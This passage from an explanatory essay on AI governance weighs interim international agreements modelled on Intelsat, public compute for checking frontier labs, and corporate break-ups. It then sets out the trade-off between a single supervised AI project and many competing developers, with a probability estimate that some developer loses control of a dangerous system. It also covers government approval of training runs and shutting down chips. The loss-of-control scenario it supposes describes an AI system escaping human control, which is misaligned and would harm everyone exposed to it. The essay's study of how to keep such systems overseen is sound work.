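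The members would renegotiate after a set number of years, when they would know more and have advanced AI to help them. Forethought models this on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964 on interim terms. The American member began with about 61% of the votes and accepted a cap of 40% in the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973.

That precedent is encouraging but not very close. The United States needed other countries to connect to the satellites, so it had a reason to compromise. A project with superintelligence might need nothing from anyone, and its strongest member could refuse to renegotiate. The other members would be safer if each kept control of something essential, such as chip factories or part of the computing power, while the interim agreement lasted.

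### Public compute and breaking companies up

Universities and regulators can't easily check claims about frontier models without large computers of their own. Marciniak argues for public research capacity partly so that researchers do not depend on the companies they are evaluating. A public data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips would have about 6% of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025. That would be enough to test many claims and train useful models, but far too little to replace a leading lab. The cost would therefore be easier to justify as a way to supervise the labs than as a way to compete with them.

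Breaking up companies would reduce concentration more directly. If a court split Google's quarter of the world's AI compute equally between two companies, their combined contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 312.5, down from 625. But the same person could still control both companies. After the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in all 34 successor companies. If a court divided SpaceX and left Musk with most of the votes in each part, he would still control all of them. A break-up could also leave each part with less money for safety work and more reason to race its rivals.

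### The conflict between safety and dispersed power

Fewer developers would be easier to supervise, but each would have more power. Inspectors could watch one project closely, and it would have no competitor to tempt it into skipping tests. With several developers, a mistake by any of them could harm everyone. If each had a 2% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, and the chances were independent, the risk that at least one of n developers did so would be

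1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is 2% for one developer, about 10% for five and 18% for ten.

The calculation assumes that each developer's risk stays the same however many there are. Cotra thinks a tighter race would leave each of them less time for safety, which would raise the total risk for five or ten developers. But a monopoly might hide its mistakes, and nobody else would have a comparable model to detect or contain them. If secrecy raised the monopoly's risk to 10%, it would be no safer than five competing developers.

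People who fear loss of control most tend to accept a single project and look for ways to divide authority over it, as Forethought does. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead prefer many developers and a society resilient enough to survive the failure of one. Cotra tries to avoid choosing between one project and many by letting one company lead while giving everyone else access to its models.

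The conflict is less severe if developers need outside approval to run the AI they build. If three governments each had to approve any large training run, they could supervise one developer more easily than ten developers. Each government would need experts who understood the proposed run, and a way to shut down the chips if the developer went ahead without permission. The governments would also have to refuse sometimes, even when a rival country was catching up and the developer promised that its next model would keep them ahead.
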